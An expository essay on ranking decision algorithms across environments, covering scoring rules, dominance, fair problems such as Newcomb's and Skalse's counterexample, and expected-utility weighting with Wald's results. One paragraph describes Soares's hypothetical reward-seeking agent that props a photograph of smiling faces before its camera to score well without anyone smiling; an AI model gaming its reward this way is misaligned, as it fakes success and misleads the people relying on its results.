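# Choosing a scoring rule for ranking decision algorithms across environments

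## What it takes to rank decision algorithms

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from each option. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed competing theories, and people who work on them often call one better than another. But a theory can do well in one kind of situation and badly in another, so ranking theories requires a way to weigh the good results against the bad. The user bentarm raised this problem in *How can we compare decision theories?*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where much informal work on decision theory appears. The post asked what people mean by a "better" decision theory. Bentarm had no doubt that one of the newer theories improved on an older one, but could not make sense of that belief without some account of which problems a decision theory is supposed to solve.

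What it takes to rank decision algorithms is still an open question. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors frequently claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance, and that such claims risk being little more than opinion. Sjölander wants a common yardstick that applies to every theory, regardless of its internal reasoning, but adds that the right yardstick depends on the perspective one takes. Sjölander takes the perspective of a policy-maker who could get everyone in a society to follow the same decision theory, for example through education, and asks which theory would produce the highest average utility.

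A programmer deciding what to install in a single machine faces a different question. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, another LessWrong post, lists eight things that "this theory is better than that one" might mean. In one, the better theory is the one whose prescription would yield more if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice. Another compares the people who actually adopt each theory, and a third compares programmers by how well the agents they build do. The eight readings do not all favour the same theory.

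In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue for a new theory by taking well-known problems one at a time and showing who ends up richer. They close by acknowledging that they would prefer a general-purpose metric, and that they do not know, at a formal level, what it would mean for a decision theory to be optimal.

### The basic terms

A *decision algorithm* is a procedure that takes in what an agent has observed and returns a choice. Its *policy* is the mapping from every possible observation to the choice it returns. Different algorithms can have the same policy. For example, one program might look up its choices in a stored list and another might work out each choice afresh, but both return the same choice for every possible observation.

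Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, make the same distinction between an "agent function", which maps each history of percepts to an action, and the "agent program" that implements it. They count timing as part of the function, which returns a null action while the program is still computing. So a chess program that finds the right move a year late has a different policy from one that finds it before the clock runs out.

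An *environment*, or universe, is a full description of how the world responds to the algorithm placed in it, ending in a payoff. Russell and Subramanian define an environment by a set of states with a fixed starting state, a function that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines what the agent perceives. Such an environment responds only to the agent's actions. Comparing decision theories requires a broader definition, because in many of the disputed problems somebody has predicted what the agent will do, or read its source code, and has acted on that knowledge before the agent does anything.

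The *payoff* is the utility an algorithm obtains in one environment, where utility is a number that measures how much the agent values the outcome. Writers often state payoffs in dollars to represent utility. A *population of environments* is the set of environments across which someone compares algorithms. It may come with *weights* (also called a prior), which are non-negative numbers that sum to one and determine how much each environment counts.

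A *scoring rule* is any rule that ranks algorithms by their payoffs over a population. Statisticians use the term differently, for rules that grade probability forecasts.

### Four choices behind a score

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, names three choices one must make before scoring an agent: what counts as an environment, how to measure success in one environment, and which distribution over environments to score the agent against. The paper works through these choices for two older problems. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 problem, an agent sees one bit at a time and has to predict the next. In Marcus Hutter's 2000 problem, the agent also acts, and the environment returns a new observation after each action.

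In Solomonoff's problem, the environments are all the Turing machines (idealised computer programs) that write bits to an output tape, so they cover every sequence a computer could produce. Hutter's version is equally broad. Others use much narrower sets. Yudkowsky and Soares want to compare theories on "fair problems", whose payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, not on which algorithm made it do so. bentarm supposed that the relevant problems were those one is likely to face in the real world, and asked whether anyone had a good formalism for that set. Soares is mainly concerned with a still harder case, in which the environment itself runs the algorithm.

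Measuring a predictor's success looks easy. Soares uses logarithmic loss, in which the agent's score for each bit is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit's actual value. In natural logarithms, a predictor that gave the correct bit probability 0.9 scores about −0.11, and one that gave it 0.5 scores about −0.69. The highest possible score is zero. Statisticians use scores of this kind to grade forecasts, and the score measures only how well the agent did in a single environment.

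Hutter measures an agent that acts by the total reward it observes, and Soares considers only environments where that total always lies between 0 and 1. This restriction makes the sum converge and puts every environment on the same scale.

An agent scored on what it observes can score well by manipulating its observations. Soares describes an agent that receives reward whenever smiling human faces appear on its video input. A very capable agent would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there, earning an excellent score even if nobody smiled. The remedy is to score what happens in the world, but that requires identifying the things that matter within a description of the world. Even for a goal as simple as making diamond, one would have to work out which parts of a Turing machine that describes the world correspond to carbon atoms. A comparison that starts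 from payoffs assumes this work has been done.

Ranking also requires a weight for each environment. In both problems, an environment's weight halves for every extra bit needed to specify it to a chosen universal computer, so simpler environments count for more. Soares explains that if a single environment carries all the weight, the highest-scoring agents will be those with that environment hard-coded into them, and the score will no longer measure learning. Any choice of weights favors some agents over others.

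A commenter under bentarm's post made a similar point with the game of paper, stone and scissors. No play is best against everything, so the commenter asked instead which play gives the best *expected* results. If the other player is equally likely to make each play, all three replies do equally well. Changing only the weights on the other player's choices can turn this tie into a ranking. Suppose someone has watched the other player and expects paper 35 times in a hundred, stone 32 times and scissors 33 times. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, then over a hundred games always playing scissors is expected to gain 3 points, while always playing paper loses 1 and always playing stone loses 2.

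In the commenter's story, playing scissors works for a while and then fails badly, because the other player catches on and shifts to stone. The observed frequencies described an opponent who ignores whom he is playing. A full description of the environment would have included how he reacts.

Soares's list leaves out a fourth choice, although his formulas make it. Both of them multiply the agent's result in each environment by that environment's weight and add up the products:

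score(X) = Σ w(E) · u(X, E)

In this expression X is the algorithm, w(E) is the weight of environment E, u(X, E) is the payoff X obtains there, and the sum runs over the whole population. Instead of adding results, one could compare algorithms by their lowest payoff, by how far they fall short of the best payoff available in each environment, or by the number of environments in which they come first. The four choices also affect each other. For example, a rule based only on the lowest payoff does not need weights, so the argument over distributions no longer matters. Rival ways of combining results have a long history in the theory of choice under uncertainty. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, axiomatically studied various criteria for choosing when the other "player" is the state of the world.

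### Three algorithms in five environments

Suppose that three algorithms, A, B and C, each face the same five environments and obtain these payoffs:

| Algorithm | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Environment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| C | 10 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The table fixes the first two choices. It has five environments and a known number for each algorithm's success in each one. The weights and the way of combining the payoffs remain open.

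One algorithm *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The order from best to worst is A, B, C in environment 1 and C, B, A in the other four, so no algorithm in the table dominates another. Dominance would be the least controversial basis for a ranking, but serious rivals seldom dominate one another, and *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) gives a schema for constructing a problem case against any decision theory. Different scoring rules will rank different rows of this table first.

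### Four decision theories and Newcomb's problem

The algorithms that people most want to rank come from four theories. In each, the agent maximises expected utility in some form, but the theories differ on what the agent should suppose when it considers an option.

Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent picks the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the expected utility given that its act A is a. This is the act that the agent would consider the best news if it learned it had performed it.

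Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent picks the act with the best causal consequences. For each possible act a, it works out what to expect if an outside intervention set its act to a, while holding fixed everything the act does not cause.

Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent picks the policy that looked best before it had observed anything, then does what that policy prescribes for its actual observation. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) recasts this as keeping the commitments one's earlier self would have wanted to make.

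An agent following Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional decision theory* (FDT) treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best result. If a twin or predictor computes the same function, the agent supposes that the other's answer changes with its own.

UDT and FDT overlap considerably. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) trace UDT to two ideas: choosing among whole policies, and imagining a change in the algorithm's logical output, where CDT imagines a change in one physical act. The second idea is central to FDT, but researchers disagree somewhat about what else FDT includes. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the funder Open Philanthropy, Rob Bensinger describes FDT as a name for the whole family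 of UDT-like approaches, while Abram Demski says that FDT may or may not be updateless.

Bensinger also remarks that people around MIRI might sort ten distinct decision algorithms into about eight theories, while a philosopher might sort them into about two. Scores are based on the payoffs of specific algorithms, so a verdict on "CDT" or "EDT" may hold only for the version tested.

The best-known case on which the theories part company is *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands before two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases, has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the transparent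 box behind. She has already made her prediction and gone. The payoffs are as follows:

| | She predicted "opaque box only" | She predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent takes both boxes, while EDT and FDT agents take only the opaque one. Sjölander uses the problem to show how people judge decision algorithms without a standard for comparing them. James Joyce wrote in 1999 that he was convinced CDT had it right, and Levinstein and Soares wrote in 2020 that EDT did, but neither gave a formal motivation.

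Scoring this problem requires the same choices as scoring any other. One is whether to model a predictor who errs one time in a hundred as one environment, with the payoffs averaged over her errors, or as two, one where she is right and one where she is wrong. If the two environments have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, a weighted average gives the same score either way, but a rule that uses the lowest payoff can give different scores.

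Ranking decision algorithms also requires deciding how much weight to give Newcomb's problem relative to the other problems an agent might face. One commenter on bentarm's post thought it might be worth accepting a theory that does poorly on Newcomb's problem, since the problem is unlikely to occur and more common problems that resemble it may reward a different strategy. Another replied that people face weaker versions all the time, because others treat them according to an estimate of what they would do, which is roughly what we call a person's character.

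## Whether one algorithm can be best everywhere

The most direct way to show that one algorithm is better than another is to show that it dominates the other. Algorithm X *weakly* dominates algorithm Y if it never does worse and sometimes does better. It *strictly* dominates Y if u(X, E) > u(Y, E) in every environment E in the population. An algorithm that was best everywhere would match or beat every rival in every environment.

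Checking for dominance doesn't require weighting the environments or comparing payoffs between them. If X dominates Y, X's weighted average is at least as high as Y's whatever the weights, so people who disagree about which environments are likely can still agree on the ranking. In the table of algorithms A, B and C, replacing the payoffs 100, 41 and 10 in environment 1 with 3, 2 and 1 would change the averages but not the dominance relations, because each comparison stays within one column.

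The drawback is that dominance leaves many pairs unranked, including every pair in that table. The LessWrong post *Splitting Decision Theories* points out that any two distinct decision theories must choose differently in some problems, and asks whether their results in those problems could establish a partial order of theories. To dominate another theory, a theory would have to do at least as well in all of them. Being undominated is much easier. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is undominated over a large enough class of environments.

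Dominance between algorithms differs from dominance between acts in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent argues that taking both boxes dominates taking one because it brings $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. That argument holds the contents of the boxes fixed. When we compare algorithms, we compare what each one ends up with, and an algorithm that takes one box usually ends up with far more than one that takes both.

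### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In the iterated version, the same two players play many rounds and remember the earlier ones.

In *How can we compare decision theories?*, bentarm gives a short proof that no strategy for this game does as well as possible against every opponent. The proof needs only two opponents. Always Defect defects in every round. Grim cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever. A strategy that opens by cooperating gets less against Always Defect than it could have, and a strategy that opens by defecting gets less against Grim than it could have. In a game of ten rounds, these are the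 highest totals a player can still reach after each opening move:

| Opening move | Against Always Defect | Against Grim |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 9 | 21 |
| Defect | 10 | 12 |

Every strategy has to make its first move before it has seen its opponent play, so no strategy can score both 10 against Always Defect and 21 against Grim. Opening with cooperation loses one point against Always Defect and opening with defection loses nine against Grim, but dominance does not take the size of a loss into account.

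The proof relies on the player not knowing who its opponent is. Decision theorists usually describe the whole problem to the agent, and an agent that knew it was playing Grim would open by cooperating. So bentarm asked whether a similar proof could show that, for any decision theory, one can construct a problem in which it does worse than some other theory.

### Problems built against a particular theory

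Bentarm tried two constructions, both involving Omega, the usual name in these puzzles for a being that predicts people almost perfectly. In one, Omega offers the agent a choice of two envelopes. The right one contains $1,000, and the left one contains $1 billion if and only if the agent does not use theory A to choose. Agents who follow A can get at most $1,000, but only because Omega bases the payment on the theory they use. Orseau and Ring's environment also targets a particular agent, which it starves.

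In Bentarm's other construction, the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour. If theories A and B really differ, then in some problem, Scenario 1, followers of A choose act a and followers of B choose act b. In Scenario 2, Omega has already simulated the agent facing Scenario 1 and has put $1,000,000 in the left envelope only if the simulated agent chose b. The right envelope contains $1,000, as before. A follower of A can get at most $1,000 in Scenario 2, whatever it chooses there.

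One commenter replied that the simulated agent knew nothing about Scenario 2, so the loss comes from ignorance, not from a flaw in theory A. Another said that the choice in Scenario 1 should depend on how likely the agent is to meet each scenario. If choosing b costs $100 in Scenario 1 and brings an extra $999,000 in Scenario 2, an agent who could plan for both should choose b when Scenario 2 is more than 1/9,990 as likely as Scenario 1. But this reply brings back the weights that dominance was supposed to make unnecessary. The second commenter was not entirely satisfied with it and wanted a theory that needed only a description of the current problem.

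*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 LessWrong post by the user drnickbone, describes a problem aimed at timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. The payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes in the problem itself. Omega announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if the simulated agent took only box B, and otherwise nothing. A TDT agent reasons that its choice will match the simulated agent's, so it takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. A CDT or EDT agent can follow that reasoning, conclude that box B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000.

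The difference there is small, but drnickbone also found a problem where it is large. Omega presents ten boxes, numbered 1 to 10, and lets the agent take one. It has already put $1,000,000 in the box that a TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. The TDT agent's best reply is to pick a box at random, with equal chances. All ten boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1 and the TDT agent has a 10% chance of getting it. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1. With enough boxes, the TDT agent's chance can be made as close to zero as one likes.

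### Skalse's problem

In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Joar Skalse gives a simpler construction that works against every theory. Suppose that followers of some theory, XDT, do at least as well as any other agent in every fair problem. Skalse defines a problem called DP(XDT), in which the agent may take either of two boxes but not both. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it, and contains $2,000 if XDT does not. The agent knows this. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, which leaves three cases:

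| XDT permits | Opaque box contains | An XDT follower gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

If XDT permits only one box, a rival theory YDT can recommend the other. Followers of YDT then get $1,000 more than followers of XDT, whichever box XDT permits.

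If XDT permits either box, the opaque box is empty, and YDT can recommend the transparent one. A YDT follower gets $1,000 for certain. An XDT follower who takes the transparent box with probability p expects to get 1,000p dollars, which is less unless p is 1. Some XDT followers may be certain to take the transparent box, and nobody does better than they do. But following XDT does not guarantee that result, and the original supposition was that following XDT is enough. (Skalse describes the lucky follower as taking the opaque box and finding $2,000, which conflicts with the rule for filling it.)

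Adding an instruction to XDT to take the better box in DP(XDT) creates a new theory, XDT+, which has the same problem in DP(XDT+). If a theory's recommendations also depend on the agent's prior beliefs, the rule for filling the box can include those beliefs.

### Whether the problem is unfair

One could reply that DP(XDT) is unfair. An environment E is fair if u(X, E) = u(Y, E) for any two algorithms X and Y with the same policy. This matches Yudkowsky's definition in *Fair problem class*, a wiki entry from 2017. For example, it is fair to offer $10 to anyone who picks a certain option, but unfair to offer it only to those who pick that option because its name comes first in the alphabet, since a person who picked it for the money would get nothing. Some writers call fair problems "decision-determined".

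Yudkowsky and Soares use a narrower definition, which requires that the agent's beliefs are accurate and that the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. This excludes bentarm's Scenario 2, where the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. The wider definition includes it because a policy covers every observation the agent might make.

DP(XDT) satisfies both definitions. Every agent faces the same two boxes and can take the better one. Whoever fills the boxes must work out what XDT permits, but does not need to know which theory the agent follows or even predict what the agent will do.

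Yudkowsky and Soares noticed a similar difficulty when comparing an FDT agent, Fiona, with a CDT agent, Carl. If someone punishes anybody who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, then Fiona always loses and Carl may win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result in that game with Carl's result in a game where someone punishes anybody who acts like Carl. However, they know of no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

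The conversion is easy for Skalse's problem, since one can score each theory in the problem built from that theory. A theory that permits only the transparent box then gets $1,000, a theory that permits only the opaque box gets nothing, and no theory can get more than $1,000. XDT can therefore be best after all, if it permits only the transparent box. However, the comparison no longer holds the world fixed, because the contents of the boxes depend on which theory is being scored.

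Newcomb's problem already has this form. The predictor studies whichever agent is going to choose, so one-boxers usually find a full box and two-boxers an empty one. Causal decision theorists such as Joyce object on these grounds that one-boxers do better only because they receive better options. As Skalse notes, nobody can make that objection to DP(XDT), where the boxes and the consequences of taking them are identical for everyone. The two problems therefore fare differently under different standards of fairness:

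| Standard | Newcomb's problem | DP(XDT) |
|---|---|---|
| The boxes have the same contents for every agent | Unfair | Fair |
| Payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do | Fair | Fair |
| As above, and any algorithm the environment consults must be the agent's own | Fair | Unfair |

Keeping Newcomb's problem while excluding Skalse's requires something like the standard in the bottom row. Neither Yudkowsky's definition nor the one he and Soares use is that strict.

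### Whether the two agents face the same problem

Another reply is to accept the payoffs but deny that the followers of XDT and YDT faced the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three ways two agents' situations can be equivalent. The situations are *physically equivalent* if the environments have the same states, actions, consequences and utilities. They are *experientially equivalent* if the agents observe the same things before choosing, and *epistemically equivalent* if the agents give the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

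In DP(XDT), the two agents' situations are physically and experientially equivalent, but they are not epistemically equivalent if each agent knows which theory it follows. An XDT follower can reason that if it takes the opaque box, XDT must permit taking it, so the box must be empty. A YDT follower cannot draw that conclusion from its own choice. If two agents face the same problem only when their situations are epistemically equivalent, YDT has not outperformed XDT on the same problem.

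This reply also disqualifies some versions of Newcomb's problem. If a CDT agent and an EDT agent each know which theory they follow, each can predict its own choice and infer what is probably in the opaque box. They then have different beliefs and so face different problems, which means the EDT agent's extra money does not show that EDT did better in the same problem. The comparison might still work between agents who cannot predict their own choices, but Skalse acknowledges that some people may not want it to depend on this.

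The epistemic standard would also leave some cells of a payoff table empty. If an environment is defined partly by the agent's beliefs, the table might have an entry for X in that environment but none for Y, and a dominance comparison needs both.

### Whether XDT chose rightly

One could also say that XDT's followers choose correctly and just end up with less money. Buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The analogy is imperfect, because lottery players do not know the winning number, while an agent in DP(XDT) knows enough to deduce what is in the opaque box.

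Skalse mentions a stronger defence. If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and if it permits only the opaque box, they get nothing. So XDT's followers do best if it permits only the transparent box. An FDT agent facing DP(FDT) would reason the same way and take the $1,000, although a CDT agent facing the same two boxes could take the $2,000.

In line with this defence, a commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* notes that an agent that wins as much as it can does not always win more than every other possible agent. Another commenter describes a problem in which Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes only that box. TDT agents take only box B and CDT agents take both boxes, so box B is full half the time. A TDT agent averages $500,000, and a CDT agent, who also collects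 the $1,000 in box A, averages $501,000. But if TDT agents started taking both boxes, box B would always be empty and everyone would get $1,000. Taking only box B is therefore best for TDT agents, even though they average less than CDT agents and Omega is equally likely to simulate either kind.

A drawback of the defence is that the right choice in DP(XDT) would have to depend on which theory the agent already follows, since YDT's followers do not seem to be making a mistake when they take the opaque box. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the agents face different problems.

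It also weakens the usual argument from Newcomb's problem. CDT's defenders have long maintained that two-boxers choose rationally and that the predictor rewards irrationality. Anyone who excuses XDT's followers for ending up poorer cannot refute these defenders merely by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer. An FDT supporter could answer that a CDT agent would have done better if its algorithm had led it to take one box, whereas an XDT agent could not have gained from a different output. But that comparison uses FDT's way of evaluating options, and CDT's defenders evaluate them differently. Caspar Oesterheld similarly argues, in a comment on *Splitting Decision Theories*, that specifying when an agent has failed in a thought experiment comes close to specifying a decision theory, because the problems that test a theory tend to be those where the right choice is not obvious.

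### The claim for updateless and functional theories

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory outperforms all others in every setting, but they claim that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT in all fair problems. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. This evidence comes from a limited set of cases, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet given a satisfactory formal definition of "fair".

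*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a more precise claim about agents that choose by searching for proofs. The UDT agent in this result goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches its possible actions for one that it can prove would lead to that outcome, and it takes the first one it finds. In a fair problem, agents who take the same action get the same outcome. If the UDT agent's axioms are true and strong enough to prove which action a rival takes in a particular fair problem and what outcome the rival gets, then the UDT agent can prove that the same action would bring it the same outcome. It therefore either takes that action or has already found one that leads to an outcome at least as good.

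The theorem is compatible with Skalse's argument because the necessary axioms can vary with the problem. For any fixed version of this UDT agent, there is still a fair problem that gives the second-best outcome to any agent that acts as that version does and the best outcome to any agent that acts differently. A version with stronger axioms can get the best outcome there, but another such problem can be constructed against it. According to a comment on the post, a strong enough axiom about consistency is sufficient, so the extra axioms need not be tailored to each problem. UDT's losses in such problems therefore seem to result more from limited proving power than from a bad way of choosing. However, the theorem covers only environments that respond to what the agent does, not those that respond to what somebody can prove about the agent.

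### Disputed cases

People who accept the idea of a fair problem still disagree about particular cases. *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample to LDT* (Yudkowsky 2016) discusses a tournament that Wei Dai proposed. LDT, or logical decision theory, is the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT. To give every entrant the same environment, Yudkowsky considers an entrant that plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against each of 98 LDT agents, without seeing their code. With the payoffs from the iterated game, an LDT entrant cooperates as the others do and gets 98 × 2 = 196 points. A CDT entrant defects against 98 cooperators and gets 98 × 3 = 294. If all the LDT agents defected, an LDT entrant would get only 98.

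Yudkowsky argues that this is unfair to the LDT entrant, which is the only one whose opponents' choices mirror its own. He adds that an agent with a slightly different algorithm, which did not see its choice as linked to the others', would do as well as the CDT agent. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* had already pointed out a drawback of such variants. Because they treat their decisions as unconnected, they will not cooperate with each other in a prisoner's dilemma.

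Yudkowsky also shows how CDT and LDT agents can disagree about what is fair. Each sees a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if the output of the LDT algorithm in this situation is to pick up the bill. The LDT agent leaves the money and the CDT agent takes it. The CDT agent thinks the situation is fair, because Omega has gone and the money is equally available to both. The LDT agent thinks it is unfair, because the same act has a terrible consequence for one algorithm and none for the other. Yudkowsky concedes that such cases technically refute the claim that LDT does well on a strictly larger class of fair problems than CDT. He also concedes that Wei Dai's tournament seems reasonably realistic.

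A similar dispute concerns a symmetrical version of the ultimatum game. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the total is $10 or less, both players get what they named, and otherwise they get nothing. When two LDT agents play each other, neither can expect more than $5 on average, by symmetry. If one of them is replaced with a rock that has "$9" painted on it, the remaining LDT agent can do no better than to name $1. The rock's side then earns $9, so the rock beats LDT in this environment.

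An LDT agent cannot profit by imitating the rock, because its opponent gives in to a natural rock but not to an agent who adopted the demand to exploit it. For example, the opponent might accept a deliberate demand for $9 slightly less than five times in nine, so the demand earns slightly less than $5 on average. The payoff therefore depends on why someone demanded $9 as well as on the amount, and defenders of LDT conclude that the game is outside the fair class. Critics find this too convenient, because playing against another user of the same theory is an ordinary situation. If that does not count as a fair problem, they argue, being the best theory for fair problems means less than it seems to.

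*Agent simulates predictor* is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate her completely and find out what she put in the opaque box, so it seems pointless to leave the other box's $1,000 behind. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but she can work out that it will take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty. A simpler agent that could not simulate her and predictably took only the opaque box would get $1,000,000. The predictor cares only about the agent's choice, which suggests that the problem is fair. But how well she predicts depends on how complicated the agent's algorithm is, so two algorithms with the same policy might get different payoffs.

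In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski discuss whether good agents should have to solve Newcomb's problem. Kosoy considers an agent that learns from repeated play. If the predictor also learns from the agent's past choices, the agent learns to take one box, because doing so for long enough gets the box filled. If the predictor only analyses the agent's code and ignores its choices, the agent learns to take both. Kosoy was never convinced that a purely logical version, with no such history, is fair. She half-seriously imagined a "predictor" consisting of one line of code that always defects, with a note explaining that it defects only because it knows the other player will.

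Demski agreed that an agent should ignore a sufficiently weak predictor, and was willing to drop the purely logical versions as a requirement. But he argued that a predictor that learns poses a similar difficulty if the agent cares much less about later rounds than about the current one. Such an agent may take both boxes every time while wishing it were an agent that predictably takes one. Kosoy replied that this agent should take both boxes, because it is willing to sacrifice the future for an immediate gain.

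### Leaving environments out

Limiting a comparison to fair problems gives every other problem a weight of zero. This choice of population can determine the winner even if everyone agrees on the payoffs. If environment 1 is removed from the table of algorithms A, B and C as unfair, C strictly dominates, scoring 45 in every remaining environment against B's 41 and A's 30. If only environment 1 is kept, A strictly dominates the other two.

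Excluding problems that target an algorithm by name is easier to defend than excluding whatever problems a favoured algorithm loses. But the exclusion is still part of the scoring rule, and the purpose of the comparison has to justify it. A programmer whose machine will meet people who punish certain algorithms has reason to include these unfair problems, while a philosopher who wants to assess reasoning on its own may not.

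Drnickbone ended *Problematic Problems for TDT* by asking whether agents are more likely to face Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, where TDT does well, or the problems designed to defeat it. The answer doesn't affect whether one algorithm dominates another, because a loss in any environment rules out dominance, however unlikely that environment is. A scoring rule can take the answer into account only if it lets gains in some environments make up for losses in others.

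## Expected utility over a distribution of environments

Averaging is the usual way to let gains in some environments make up for losses in others. Russell and Subramanian score a policy f over a population of environments with this formula:

V(f) = Σ p(E) · V(f, E)

Soares also uses this weighted sum, in which each environment E is weighted by its probability p(E). The payoff V(f, E) is the utility of the sequence of states that results when f operates in E.

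The utility function in this formula is the designer's, and the agent need not represent it. The formula can therefore score both programs that look up their choices in a stored list and programs that calculate expected utilities. Russell and Subramanian call an agent perfectly rational for a population if no possible policy scores higher than its own. Real machines often cannot compute that policy in time, so Russell and Subramanian also look for the best program a given machine can run.

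### Why the best policy is Bayesian

Dominance could not rank the two opening moves in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma against an unknown opponent, but weighting the possible opponents can. Suppose Grim has weight p and Always Defect has weight 1 − p. Using the totals from the earlier table, the best strategy that opens by cooperating has an expected score of 9(1 − p) + 21p = 9 + 12p, and the best one that opens by defecting has an expected score of 10(1 − p) + 12p = 10 + 2p. Cooperating first is better if p is more than one tenth.

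A Bayesian starts with a prior and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. With the same p, a Bayesian would open the same way and then identify the opponent from its first move. If the opponent defected, it must be Always Defect, and the best reply is to defect in the nine remaining rounds. If it cooperated, it must be Grim, and the best reply is to cooperate until the last round and defect then, since Grim can no longer retaliate. After a cooperative opening, these replies earn the 9 and 21 points used in the score.

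The same reasoning works more generally. The value of a reply to an observation is a sum over environments. Each environment contributes its prior weight, times the probability that it produces the observation, times the reply's payoff there, so environments that can't produce the observation contribute nothing. Dividing by the total probability of the observation turns the prior weights into a Bayesian's posterior weights. This scales every reply's total by the same factor, so it doesn't change which reply is best. A policy that makes the best reply to every observation therefore also has the highest score before any observation is made.

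This argument assumes that the payoff after one observation does not depend on what the policy would have done after a different one. That assumption can fail when the environment contains a predictor, and the two calculations may then favour different policies.

### Which weights favour which algorithm

With equal weights on the five environments in the table of algorithms A, B and C, the average payoffs are 44 for A, 41 for B and 38 for C. Now put weight w on environment 1 and share the rest equally among the other four. A scores 30 + 70w, B scores 41 and C scores 45 − 35w, which gives these winners:

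| Weight on environment 1 | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Below 4/35 (about 0.114) | C |
| Between 4/35 and 11/70 (about 0.157) | B |
| Above 11/70 | A |

Small disagreements about weights can reverse the whole ranking. Someone who puts 0.1 on environment 1 ranks C first and A last, while someone who puts 0.2 on it ranks A first and C last. B wins only in a narrow range of weights. At w = 1/7, for example, B scores 41 and A and C each score 40.

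### Wald's complete class results

None of the three algorithms dominates another, and each is best for some weights. Abraham Wald proved general results that connect these two facts. In Wald's setting, a statistician chooses a procedure for turning data into decisions and suffers a loss that depends on an unknown state of nature. The state corresponds to the environment, and the expected loss to the payoff with its sign reversed. Statisticians call a procedure "admissible" if no other procedure dominates it, and "Bayes" if it has the lowest average loss under some prior.

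The connection is closest when there are finitely many environments and every payoff is finite. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, recall two standard results for this case:

- If every environment has a positive weight, an algorithm with the highest average is undominated, because any algorithm that dominated it would have a higher average still.
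- Every undominated algorithm has the highest average for some choice of weights.

The first result can fail if some weights are zero. If environment 1 has no weight, C ties with an algorithm that gets 5 there and 45 everywhere else, even though C dominates it.

The second result requires the comparison to include random mixtures of algorithms. Suppose B got 39 in every environment instead of 41. Neither A nor C would dominate it, yet no weights would make it best, because under any weights either A or C has a weighted average of at least 40. But an algorithm that runs A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3 has an expected payoff of exactly 40 in every environment, so it dominates the weakened B.

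In the proof, each algorithm is a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in each environment. Once mixtures are included, the points form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. If an algorithm is undominated, a flat surface through its point separates this set from the points that would be better in every environment, and the tilt of that surface gives the weights.

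In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove that if environments respond only to what an agent does, several agents can be combined into one whose expected reward in every environment is the weighted average of their expected rewards. The combined agent behaves like one that picks one of the original agents at random at the start and acts as that agent throughout.

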